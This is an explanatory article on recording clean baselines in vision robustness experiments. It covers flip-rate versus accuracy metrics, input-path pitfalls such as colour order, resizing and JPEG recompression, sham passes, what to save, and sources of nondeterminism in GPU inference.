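# Clean baselines in vision robustness experiments: separating the effect of a perturbation from run-to-run variation

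## What a clean baseline is and why it is recorded first

A vision robustness experiment tests how much a trained image model's output depends on details of the image that should not matter or that an attacker could control. The experimenter runs a model with fixed weights on an image, deliberately changes the image, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. This change is called the perturbation. Some perturbations imitate effects common in ordinary photographs, such as sensor noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Others are adversarial, meaning an algorithm searches for a small change that makes this particular model fail, and some are physical, such as a printed patch stuck to an object.

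The clean reference run, commonly called the "clean baseline", is the set of stored outputs on the unmodified images. "Clean" means only that the experimenter has not altered the image, so a clean photograph can still be dark, blurry or wrongly labelled.

A robustness experiment compares a model's output on an image before and after a perturbation, but the two outputs can differ for other reasons even when the model is fixed. The software may resize the picture differently, the graphics processor may round differently, or a language model may pick its words at random. So the experimenter needs to know what the model outputs for the untouched image under the same conditions, and how much that output varies when nothing changes.

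### What the model puts out

A classifier picks one class from a fixed list. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label, and its probability is the confidence. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

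Suppose a three-class model outputs logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1.0 for fox. Softmax converts these to 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03, so the label is cat, the confidence is 0.67 and the margin between the top two logits is 0.8. A slight blur that changes the logits to 3.6, 3.5 and 1.0 keeps the label the same but shrinks the margin to 0.1. Slightly more blur may flip the label to dog. An experimenter who stored only labels would see the flip but not the shrinking margin before it.

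A model's confidence can differ from its accuracy, and the size of the gap varies between models, so a confidence of 0.67 does not mean that the model is right two times in three.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size, a class label and a score. The length of the list can change from one run to the next, so before comparing two runs, the experimenter must match their boxes, usually by how much they overlap.

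Vision-language models take an image and a question and return text, which experimenters usually reduce to a label. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark of 133 image-corruption settings, uses multiple-choice questions and extracts the chosen letter from the reply. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option and takes the most probable one. This avoids random word choice and badly formatted replies, and gives a margin between answer options as well as a label.

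### The true label and the model's own answer

Researchers can compare the model's output on a perturbed image with the true label, to see whether accuracy fell, or with its output on the clean image, to see whether the answer changed.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define corruption robustness and perturbation robustness separately in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For a classifier f and an image x with true label y, corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c. Perturbation robustness is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), averaged over a set of small perturbations ε, and its formula does not include the true label.

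The two can disagree on as few as four images:

| Image | True label | Clean answer | Perturbed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | wolf |
| 3 | bus | truck | bus |
| 4 | pear | apple | apple |

The model gets two of the four images right both before and after the perturbation, so accuracy is unchanged. But the perturbation changed half the answers. It caused an error on image 2 and happened to correct one on image 3.

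Images that the model gets right both times add equally to both accuracies, so the drop in accuracy is the share of images that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. Saxena and colleagues call these harmful and helpful flips, and in one of their tests the two nearly cancelled. Histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values, caused 2.7% harmful and 2.6% helpful flips on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, averaged over nine models, for a net drop of 0.1 percentage points. Their sample had 532 questions, so on average about 28 answers per model changed between right and wrong, while the number of correct answers fell by less than one.

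This count also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If image 4 had gone from apple to peach, a third answer would have changed without affecting accuracy or either kind of flip. Wani and colleagues shifted images slightly and asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, the same questions again. The answer went from right to wrong in 694 of 27,944 trials and from wrong to right in 618, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points while correctness changed in 4.7% of trials. They report a flip rate of 6.2% for the same perturbation, counting every changed answer. Most of the gap is presumably wrong answers changing to other wrong answers, but the comparison is rough because the flip rate is an average over four image subsets.

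Using the model's own clean answer as the reference requires no labels, so it works on raw camera footage. That doesn't make it a better reference than the correct label, because a low flip rate can mean that the model was barely using the image to begin with. A classifier that says "cat" to every picture, for example, is perfectly consistent. The results of Wani and colleagues include a milder case. Of the eight models they compare on one benchmark, the smallest, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, changed its answers least under text overlays, but it was also the least accurate, at 33.0% where guessing among four options gives about 25%.

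Scoring against the true label has the opposite weakness. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* that accuracy can reward a change that happens to correct an original error. They report that two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had similar clean accuracy on science questions (93.2% and 91.8%), but flip rates of 9.6% and 21.7% under slight exposure shifts. Interpreting those flip rates also requires knowing how often each model changes its answer to an untouched image, since only the excess over that can be attributed to the exposure shift.

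Papers on adversarial attacks also differ in what they count as a success, and the difference often gets little notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions in a footnote that many papers require the original image to be correctly classified before an attack on it can count, while others accept any change of answer. A third, careless rule is to count every wrong answer after the attack. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has a clean error of 23.9% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, so under this rule an attack that does nothing would count as successful on 23.9% of images.

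### Why the clean run comes before the perturbation

The most immediate reason to record a clean baseline first is that it exposes a broken set-up, because published models come with accuracies to check against. If someone loads the ResNet-50 weights with the published error of 23.9% and measures 35% on the same test set, something in the set-up is wrong, perhaps swapped colour channels or the wrong crop. If they run the perturbed test first, the same fault looks like sensitivity to the perturbation.

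Sometimes the clean accuracy is unexpected and the cause is only partly clear. Wani and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 65.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 44.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version, though one would expect the larger model to do better. They attribute this to their method of scoring answer options, rule out numerical precision because all sizes ran in the same number format, and state that their conclusions do not rest on the 32B model. That seems the right way to handle it. The 32B model also had the highest flip rate of the Qwen models under text overlays, 34.3%, which would look like a finding about large models if the clean accuracy were not reported with it.

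A match with the published figure is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because two set-ups can have the same average accuracy and still disagree on individual images. Accuracy did not change in the four-image table for the same reason.

The clean run also shows which images the model already got wrong. Researchers need its stored answer for every image to separate predictions that changed from right to wrong from those that changed from wrong to right, and to remove errors that would count as successes even for an attack that does nothing. An average accuracy copied from a paper is not enough, because it doesn't show which images the model got wrong.

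Then there is scale. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, reviewed 53 studies and describe robustness as "a relative, rather than absolute, measure of model performance". A drop of seven points means little until one knows where it started, and preferably also where the bottom is. Saxena and colleagues measured both, by running each model on clean images and again with the image removed. The worst results for Qwen3-VL-4B on their two question sets show what this adds:

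| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy with no image | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Largest drop under any perturbation | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 70% | 77% |

On MMMU-Pro, the image adds only 7.1 points of accuracy, so a loss of 7.4 leaves the model slightly less accurate than with no image. On MMBench, the worst perturbation removes a little over half of what the image adds, even though the model loses more points there and keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy than on MMMU-Pro. (The no-image accuracies and the percentages kept are calculated from the published figures.) Hendrycks and Dietterich define a summary score, relative corruption error, that subtracts the model's clean error, unlike their plain corruption error.

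The last reason to record the clean baseline first is to keep the experimenter from choosing it after seeing the perturbed results. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed benchmark would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking", and a clean reference can be cherry-picked too. Suppose three clean runs of one model give 35.0%, 35.2% and 35.7%. Choosing among them afterwards can shift the apparent effect of every perturbation by up to 0.7 points. One clean figure also serves many comparisons. In VLM-RobustBench, the same clean accuracy enters all 133 differences for a given model and question set. On 532 questions, three extra correct answers in the clean run would raise every drop by almost 0.6 points, and the benchmark classifies drops of up to one point as benign.

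### The Carlini checklist

The usual statement of the norm is the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Carlini and colleagues wrote it for people proposing defences against adversarial attacks, after many published defences had failed under re-examination. The section on common severe flaws, which can invalidate a robustness claim, includes instructions to report the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy when not under attack) and to perform basic sanity tests on the attack.

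The sanity tests are checks on direction:

- An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step.
- A larger perturbation budget should give a higher success rate.
- At very high distortion, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If an attacker may change each pixel by half the full brightness range, any image can become a plain grey square, and a model that still scores well on grey squares points to a bug in the experiment.

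The same logic applies at the other end of the scale, where a perturbation of size zero should return the clean result.

Carlini and colleagues give a different reason for reporting clean accuracy from those above. They are concerned that a defence that ruins performance on ordinary images may be useless in practice. The sanity tests are meant to catch a faulty set-up. The checklist also has no item for repeating the clean run to see whether the result changes, which is a gap for anyone who wants to interpret small differences. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient", but they included each one because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed.

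### Where else a difference can come from

Six sources of variation can make two outputs differ or make a measured difference unrepresentative. In the table, "seed" means the number that starts a random number generator and so determines the random choices that follow.

| Source | What varies | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | Decoding, resizing or cropping yields different pixels | One input path for clean and perturbed images |
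| Arithmetic | The processor adds numbers in another order and rounds differently | Deterministic settings on the same hardware |
| Sampling | A language model draws its words at random | Always taking the likeliest word, or fixing the seed |
| Attack randomness | The noise pattern or the attack's starting point differs | Repeating over attack seeds |
| Training seed | Retraining produces other weights | Repeating over trained models |
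| Finite test set | Another set of images gives another accuracy | More images, and an interval around the result |

Each row of the table needs its own remedy. Saxena and colleagues fix one seed for choosing their questions, another for generating the perturbations and a third for models that have to sample their words. A rerun should then come out nearly the same, but it would still show only the effect of one noise pattern per image on the same fifth of the questions. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that found at least ten random starting points effective for an attack. Using several starting points samples the variation that a fixed seed would hide.

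Readers also need to know which row a reported spread belongs to. Wani and colleagues report a standard deviation of at most 0.005 across four runs for their flip rates, and describe the differences between model sizes as far larger than run-to-run noise. Each run used a different subset of 3,500 images, so the figure mainly measures variation from the finite test set. It shows that the average flip rate hardly depends on which images are drawn. It does not show whether the same image gets the same answer twice, which would require a repeat clean run on identical images.

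Showing that clean runs do not differ from one another requires different evidence from showing that a perturbation has no effect. Two clean runs that agree on every image establish the first claim but not the second. Their agreement does make the second much easier to test, because any answer that then changes must have changed because of something in the perturbed run. If two clean runs differ on 2% of images, however, a 2% difference between a perturbed run and a clean run is very little evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

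A small effect is not necessarily real just because it repeats exactly. Saxena and colleagues found that some mild perturbations, such as slight darkening, raised accuracy on MMBench by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Most of their models decode without randomness and the perturbation seeds are fixed, so the gain might well reappear in every rerun. But on 869 questions it amounts to fewer than two answers per model, and they do not draw strong conclusions from it.

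## Fixing the input path and saving the reference run

An image model takes a tensor as input, which for a colour photograph is a grid of numbers with three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. To make the tensor from a JPEG file, software decompresses the file, converts the colours, resizes the picture, usually crops it, and then converts and rescales the numbers. These steps make up the input path.

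The input path can distort a robustness experiment in two ways. If clean and perturbed images take different paths, the measured effect of the perturbation includes the effect of that difference. If all images take the same path, but it differs from the one the developers used in training, clean accuracy is too low and the effect of the perturbation may also change.

Writing the input path as a single function and calling it for every image fixes the first problem. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) does this for a font classifier, using one shared function to pad, resize and normalise the image before every model call, in both batch evaluation and the deployed service.

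Most systematic measurements of input paths date from 2018 to 2023 and cover the classifiers and detectors of that time. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, a set of versions of ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes) that differ only in the decoder or the resizing method. The team stored the processed images as plain arrays to avoid further compression and tested 13 pretrained classifiers, changing one step at a time. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) then used ImageNet-S to rank models by how little their accuracy varied across decoders and resizing methods, treating the input path itself as a perturbation.

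*SysNoise* (2023) covers more than 20 models, including object detectors. It trained each model with one fixed set-up and then changed the set-up at test time. The table shows the drop in score for a classifier that started at 76.4% accuracy and a detector that started at 37.4 mAP (mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, here on a scale of 0 to 100).

| Change at test time | ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy points lost | Faster R-CNN detector, mAP points lost |
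|---|---|---|
| Decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing method, worst case | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| All changes combined | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The last row also includes changes inside the network and in the box calculation, so the input path accounts for only part of it.

### Decoding and colour

A JPEG file represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, which the decoder computes to recover the pixels. Some decoders use a faster approximation, and they round differently, so the same file can give slightly different pixel values in the image and video libraries Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg.

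For the pretrained models that Wang and colleagues tested, switching among these three libraries changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points. A fourth decoder, Nvidia's DALI, gave accuracies 0.7 to 2.0 points higher, probably because the models were trained on images that came through DALI, not because DALI decodes better. The paper describes the models as trained with Pillow, but its four MobileNetV2 models have the same accuracies under DALI as the MobileNetV2 models in *SysNoise*, whose training images came through DALI. DALI also resized the training images in *SysNoise*, so some of the loss in the "decoder" row may come from resizing.

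Decoding images with FFmpeg made no difference to the pretrained models, but when Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images decoded with Pillow, it lost 1.1 points on images decoded with FFmpeg. Keeping the decoder fixed is safer than assuming that two libraries are interchangeable.

A much bigger error comes from the order of the colour channels. OpenCV loads images as blue, green and red by default, while PyTorch and TensorFlow models usually expect red first. A perturbation script that uses OpenCV can therefore give the model images with red and blue swapped, while the clean images, loaded with Pillow, have the right order. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) reports that this mistake lowered the accuracy of six classifiers by 11 to 14 percentage points. One version of ResNet-50 fell from 77.4% to 63.2%. It still classified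 most images correctly, so the drop could easily be mistaken for the effect of a moderately strong corruption.

Smaller colour differences come from the conversion itself. JPEG files and most video formats store brightness separately from colour, and Dakkak and colleagues found that Pillow and OpenCV convert this format to red, green and blue inconsistently, with visible differences at edges. In SysNoise, converting images to a video colour format and back lowered accuracy by 0.09 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.21 points for Swin-Tiny, a transformer-based classifier. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a step that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

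Photographs taken for an experiment can differ before they are saved as files. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites a study by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images were classified differently across mobile devices, partly because of compression formats and the cameras' own image processing. If someone photographs an object without a patch on one phone and with the patch on another, the comparison includes the effect of changing phones as well as the effect of the patch.

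### Resizing and cropping

To resize an image, software has to compute pixel values at positions where the original has none. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen.

Even nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest of these methods, gives different results in different libraries. When a 6-by-6 image shrinks to 3 by 3, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly between old ones, so the library has to round one way or the other. When Wang and colleagues tried this on a black-and-white test pattern, Pillow returned an entirely black image and OpenCV an entirely white one.

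Pillow's and OpenCV's bilinear resizing differ mainly when an image shrinks a lot. Pillow widens the averaging window so that every original pixel contributes, while OpenCV's standard bilinear mode still uses only four original pixels for each output pixel. At a quarter of the original width and height, OpenCV ignores three quarters of the pixels. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Pillow's bilinear method and measured 76.6% accuracy with the same method at test time, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. A configuration file that lists only "bilinear" therefore omits the choice of library, which changed accuracy by 1.3 points in this test.

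The resizing method also affects how much of a perturbation reaches the model. Suppose a script adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels to every pixel, and the loader then halves the image's width and height. Averaging each block of four pixels reduces the noise to 10 levels, while picking one pixel from each block leaves it at 20. So two labs that use the same noise setting but resize images differently can test different amounts of noise.

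Resizing can even remove a perturbation completely, so that the model can't respond to it. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of different images that become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. It does this by adding a pattern whose values cancel in the weighted average. For bicubic resizing, the method works in both Pillow and torchvision, the two image libraries that the vision-language models' input processors offer. These pairs are constructed, and none of the 200 ordinary benchmark images in the study had a size at which the scale factor was a whole number. But they show why an experimenter should record whether the perturbation is applied before or after resizing, and at what resolution.

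Resizing can change an object's shape as well as its detail. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models trained on hospital ultrasound images on images from a cheap handheld probe. When the loader stretched each image to fit, the average measurement error was 49.5 mm. When it kept the proportions and padded the borders, the error fell to 16.6 mm on the same images with the same weights. Stretching had squashed the heads along one axis, so the models measured every head too small. Someone who ran only the first version would have attributed to the probe an error about three times too large, though a real gap between the devices remained with padding.

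Even when clean and perturbed images go through the same input path, the choice of path can reverse a result. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake image gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. For a detector built on the AlexNet network, the clean scores were almost the same whether the loader resized images to 512 pixels (0.740) or left them at their original size (0.735). JPEG compression then raised the first score to 0.762 and lowered the second to 0.693, a difference that could not be predicted from the clean scores. The paper attributes the increase partly to a bias in the dataset's file formats.

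Cropping comes before or after resizing, depending on the model. For Google's Inception-v3 classifier, the usual recipe keeps the central 87.5% of the image's width and height and resizes that region to 299 by 299 pixels. Without the crop, objects appear an eighth smaller and the input also includes the margins. If only the clean images are cropped, the measured perturbation effect includes both changes.

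Dakkak and colleagues write that omitting the centre crop changes top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct) by 1.45 to 7.5 points. In their table, however, Inception-v3 lost 0.14 points, MobileNet lost 2.0, and the other four classifiers lost about 1.5 each. *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020) repeats the sentence and the table, and states that the figures cover the entire ImageNet validation set. The larger range may come from models left out of the table, but the published numbers support a loss of up to 2 points.

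### Number types and normalisation

Decoded pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most code divides them by 255, subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, a step called normalisation. A script must convert the values back to whole numbers to save an altered image in an ordinary format, and a value of 127.9 then becomes 128 if the code rounds or 127 if it truncates.

Dakkak and colleagues tested one such detail, whether type conversion comes before or after normalisation. Switching the order changed the top-1 accuracies in their table by at most 0.02 points, although it visibly altered their example image. They use the term "silent errors" for mistakes that spoil only a few inputs. Experimenters can ignore an error of this size if they compare only averages, but not if they count individual changed answers.

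Using the wrong normalisation constants does more damage. With the averages and standard deviations commonly used for ImageNet models, red-channel values run from about −2.1 for black to 2.2 for white. With Inception-v3's constants, they run from −1 to 1. If a model trained on the first range is given the second, its input images have less than half the intended contrast, and reduced contrast is itself a standard corruption in robustness tests.

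Normalisation also changes the units of an attack. An adversarial budget of 8 brightness levels equals 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the code adds 8/255 after normalisation, it changes the red channel by less than 2 levels, because normalisation divides that channel by its standard deviation of 0.229. The model then looks more robust than it is.

Sometimes there is no single correct path, as with satellite images, which different providers scale differently. *PRUE* (2026), a method for finding field boundaries in such images, includes a way to measure how much this matters. For each image, it takes the model's score m under the reference normalisation and under J plausible alternatives, and computes

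sensitivity = (|m_ref − m_1| + … + |m_ref − m_J|) / J.

The absolute values keep gains and losses from cancelling.

### The sham pass

In a sham pass, the images go through the whole perturbation code with the perturbation set to zero, such as noise with zero variance, an adversarial budget of zero, or a patch with no area. A neutral patch, such as a plain grey square, is a different control because it changes the image. If the resulting tensors match those of the clean run bit for bit, the surrounding code introduces no changes of its own. This comparison doesn't require running the model. If the tensors differ, running the model on the sham images shows how much the difference affects the results.

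One common difference between the clean and perturbed input paths is the number of times the images are JPEG-compressed. The clean images come straight from the dataset's original JPEG files. To make the perturbed images, a script opens the same files, crops them, adds noise and saves the results as new JPEGs, so they have been compressed twice by the time the model reads them. The crop usually shifts the picture relative to JPEG's 8-by-8 pixel blocks, so the new blocks straddle the old ones and the second compression adds new rounding errors to those from the first.

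How much this affects results depends on the task and the compression. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, 2021) describes earlier experiments by Mandelli and colleagues that included this misalignment. All their models did worse on low-quality images, but the drop tended to be smaller for ordinary image classifiers than for models for forensic tasks such as spotting generated images. *Deep Layers Beware* (Nayak and Friedland) confirms an earlier finding that even substantial compression need not reduce classification accuracy significantly. Recompression may therefore not matter in a given experiment, but the experimenter has to check.

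With three sets of outputs, the total drop splits into two parts:

original − perturbed = (original − sham) + (sham − perturbed).

Suppose accuracy is 76.0% on the original images, 74.8% after the sham pass and 69.5% after the perturbation. The total drop is 6.5 points, of which 1.2 come from processing and 5.3 from the perturbation. Without the sham pass, the experimenter would have attributed all 6.5 points to the perturbation.

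Unlike accuracy drops, counts of changed answers do not add up in this way. If the sham pass changes an answer from dog to wolf and the noise changes it back to dog, the image counts as changed in both parts but unchanged in the total.

A sham pass at zero strength can also miss side effects of the perturbation code, because some image functions return the input untouched at that setting. Rotating an image by five degrees, for example, blurs it slightly through interpolation, which a zero-degree rotation doesn't need. One option is to rotate the image by five degrees and back, which overstates the blur but shows whether it matters. JPEG compression has no zero setting, since even the highest quality level involves some rounding.

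The split also assumes that processing lowers accuracy by about the same amount with and without the perturbation. Results on ImageNet-C suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### The matching clean condition for ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation images. Their procedure measures a model's error on the clean images and then on the corrupted ones, which they "saved as lightly compressed JPEGs". They point out that an image with added noise therefore also has some compression damage. The clean images don't have that extra damage, so the benchmark has the same mismatch as the script above.

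For an exact match, the clean images should be resized, cropped and JPEG-compressed with the same settings as the corrupted ones, but without the corruption. The description "lightly compressed" is too vague to reproduce, so the settings have to come from the public code that generates the dataset.

The benchmark's leaderboard uses images of 224 by 224 pixels. A standard ImageNet loader resizes an image's shorter side to 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. If the image is already 224 by 224, this trims its margins, and the model receives only the central 87.5% of its width and height. The corrupted files should therefore go to the model without resizing or cropping.

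*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the released JPEG files with the same corruptions applied in memory, so that no saving takes place. These are the accuracies of Inception-v3 under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five strengths:

| Training | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With added noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

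Training with noise improves accuracy by 27 points on images kept in memory but by less than 4 on the released files. Storage also changes which model looks better on fog and contrast. The ordinary model does better at all five strengths of both in memory, but on the released files the noise-trained model is ahead at the three mildest strengths of each.

The paper tentatively attributes the difference to JPEG artefacts. Image size might also play a part, since Inception-v3 normally takes 299-by-299 images and the standard ImageNet-C files are smaller. If compression is the main cause, the damage comes from compressing noise, and a sham pass would reveal little of it. Light compression of a clean photograph is unlikely to cause a loss near 27 points, so nearly all of the noise-trained model's loss would be counted in the perturbation part of the split. To measure this damage, the experimenter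 needs a fourth condition in which the model receives the perturbed image without the JPEG step.

Hendrycks and Dietterich still recommend using the released files rather than corrupting images in memory, so that everyone tests on identical images. That is a good reason to use saved images, but it doesn't require JPEG. They released the smaller CIFAR-10-C as plain arrays, which preserve every pixel value. For a new experiment, saving images as arrays or in a lossless format such as PNG gives the same repeatability without the extra damage from JPEG compression.

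Anyone using existing results can at least keep corruptions applied in memory separate from those saved on disk. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists them as separate conditions for this reason. The models in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) take 64-by-64 images. Shrinking ImageNet-C files to that size could also have altered the corruptions, so the paper uses Tiny-ImageNet-C, whose images are already 64 by 64.

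### What to save

The reference run is useful later only if its files record what happened. The table lists what to keep and what you can check with each item when a perturbed run gives a different result.

| Save | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Image identifiers | Which clean output belongs to which perturbed output? |
| Hashes of the image files | Did both runs start from the same files? |
| Hashes of the tensors | Did the input path produce the same pixels? |
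| Hash of the weights | Is this the same model? |
| Every input step, in order, with its settings | Which step could have changed the pixels? |
| Software and driver versions | Could an update explain the difference? |
| Hardware, batch size and numerical precision | Could the arithmetic have come out differently? |
| All logits | How close was each answer to changing? |
| All boxes and scores before thresholding | Did a detection disappear, or did its score only drop? |

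A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If one byte changes, the hash almost certainly changes. Comparing hashes in pipeline order narrows down a fault quickly. If the hashes of the image files match but those of the tensors don't, the input path has changed. If the tensors and weights both match but the logits differ, the difference comes from how the model ran.

*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) treats that last case as a fault in its own right. It defines an inconsistency as a different prediction for the same image, weights, prompt and decision rule when only the software and hardware running the model differ. Batch size and precision belong on the list because both can change how the processor rounds.

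MLModelScope, the evaluation platform that Dakkak and colleagues built, records much of this in a text file called a manifest. The file lists the model, the software versions and each input step, and the platform runs the steps in the order listed. The manifest omits the hardware so that it can work on many machines, but a reference run needs a record of the hardware too. Dakkak and colleagues point out that a container can't specify processor settings such as multithreading, so packaging the software in one is not enough.

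Saving all the logits for 50,000 images and 1,000 classes takes only 200 megabytes at four bytes per number. If only the top five logits are saved for each image, the clean score is missing for any class outside those five that the model predicts after the perturbation.

Detectors need more care, because most programs discard low-scoring boxes before writing any output. If the cut-off is 0.50, a box whose score drops from 0.51 is missing from the file whether its new score is 0.49 or 0.01. It is worth saving the boxes from before the cut-off, as well as the final boxes and the version of the code that produced them. In *SysNoise*, changing whether that code adds 1 when calculating a box's coordinates lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 2.4 mAP.

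### The acceptance test

The experimenter should set a tolerance for the difference between the clean run's accuracy and the published accuracy before starting the run, because it is tempting after a disappointing result to decide that half a point is close enough.

The usual statistical margin is too wide for this check. For a classifier with 76% accuracy on 50,000 images, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 points, but that interval describes how accuracy would vary with other images. Here the images and weights are the same, so a correct set-up should reproduce the expected accuracy much more closely.

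The table of Dakkak and colleagues gives an idea of how close the measured accuracy should be to the reported one. The two were within 0.04 points of each other for five of the six classifiers. Inception-v3 measured 78.41%, which is 0.36 points below the reported 78.77%. A tolerance of 0.1 points would accept the other five, and would reject all six if the centre crop were missing. It would also reject Inception-v3 as they ran it, which seems right, since something in that set-up evidently differed from the original. A tolerance of 0.6 points would accept that run, but it would also accept the same model without the crop, at 78.27%.

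If the test fails, an accuracy loss of more than 10 points suggests swapped colour channels, and a loss of one or two points suggests a problem with the crop, the resizing method or the decoder. When the experiment uses private images with no published accuracy, the same code can be run on a public test set first.

Some faults are too small for this test to detect. The order of type conversion changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points, and the colour conversion in SysNoise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.09 points. Such a fault will rarely matter if it affects clean and perturbed images alike. One that affects only the perturbed images will still show up as a difference between the hashes of the sham tensors and those of the clean run.

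## Making inference repeatable

A model with fixed weights and no random operations can return slightly different logits for the same tensor on two runs. Computing the logits involves adding many millions of products, and the processor rounds after each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change an image's predicted label if its two highest logits are almost equal. Anyone who counts changed labels therefore has to know which parts of the arithmetic stay the same between the clean run and the perturbed run.

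### Why the order of addition matters

Models store most of their values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, show the consequence with a toy format that keeps only one digit, so that 11 has to become 10. The sum of 7, 4 and −5 then depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

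(7 + 4) − 5 = 10 − 5 = 5

7 + (4 − 5) = 7 − 1 = 6

The correct answer is 6. The first version loses a unit when it rounds 11 down, and nothing later restores it.

Real floating-point formats behave the same way, but the difference appears in later digits. In the slides for the paper, Schlögl and colleagues add the square root of 2, e and π in two orders and get 7.274088044421934 and 7.274088044421933.

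Each layer of a network passes such differences on to the next. Schlögl and colleagues compared the outputs of every layer of a small ResNet-18 classifier on different processors. The number of distinct results tended to grow from layer to layer. But the results moved closer together after each ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so discards any differences among those values. One convolution merged results that had diverged.

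### What changes the order in practice

On a graphics processor (GPU), thousands of threads work on parts of a sum at the same time. One way to combine the parts is an atomic addition, in which each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) took the operations that PyTorch documents as nondeterministic, ran them 10,000 times on an Nvidia H100, and saw variation in only a handful. The average relative variation was at most about five parts per million. The handful includes transposed convolutions, which some image models use to enlarge their internal feature maps, for instance to label every pixel. It does not include the ordinary convolutions that make up most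 of an image classifier.

Ordinary convolutions can also vary because the software may choose different algorithms from one session to the next. A GPU library has several algorithms for the same convolution, and the fastest one depends on the GPU and the size of the layer. Some software times them before processing the first image and then uses the fastest, so when two are about equally fast, other activity on the machine can change which one is chosen. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same model on the same input 33 times on one Nvidia P100, starting a new session each time. The software chose six different sequences of algorithms, which gave four different outputs. Since the choice normally stays fixed within a session, two clean runs in one session would not reveal this variation.

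Batch size can change a model's outputs because a library may use one routine for 64 images and another for a single image. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026), the first result of a batched matrix multiplication may not be bit-for-bit identical to the result of multiplying the first pair of matrices alone.

The number format also affects the result because it determines how much the processor rounds. On Nvidia GPUs since the Ampere generation, PyTorch can use a format called TF32, which keeps only the first 10 of the 23 bits that hold a single-precision number's digits, or about three decimal digits instead of seven. By default, TF32 is off for matrix multiplications but on for convolutions, so the convolutions in a classifier set to single precision round their inputs more coarsely on these GPUs than on older ones. With the half-precision formats float16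 and bfloat16, the GPU normally adds up the products in single precision, but some GPUs may round partial sums to half precision for speed. PyTorch allows this by default for bfloat16.

Transformers involve another choice, the implementation of their attention layers, which weigh every part of the input against every other part. PyTorch has four implementations, called backends, and selects one while the model runs. Each backend adds numbers in its own order, so their results may differ.

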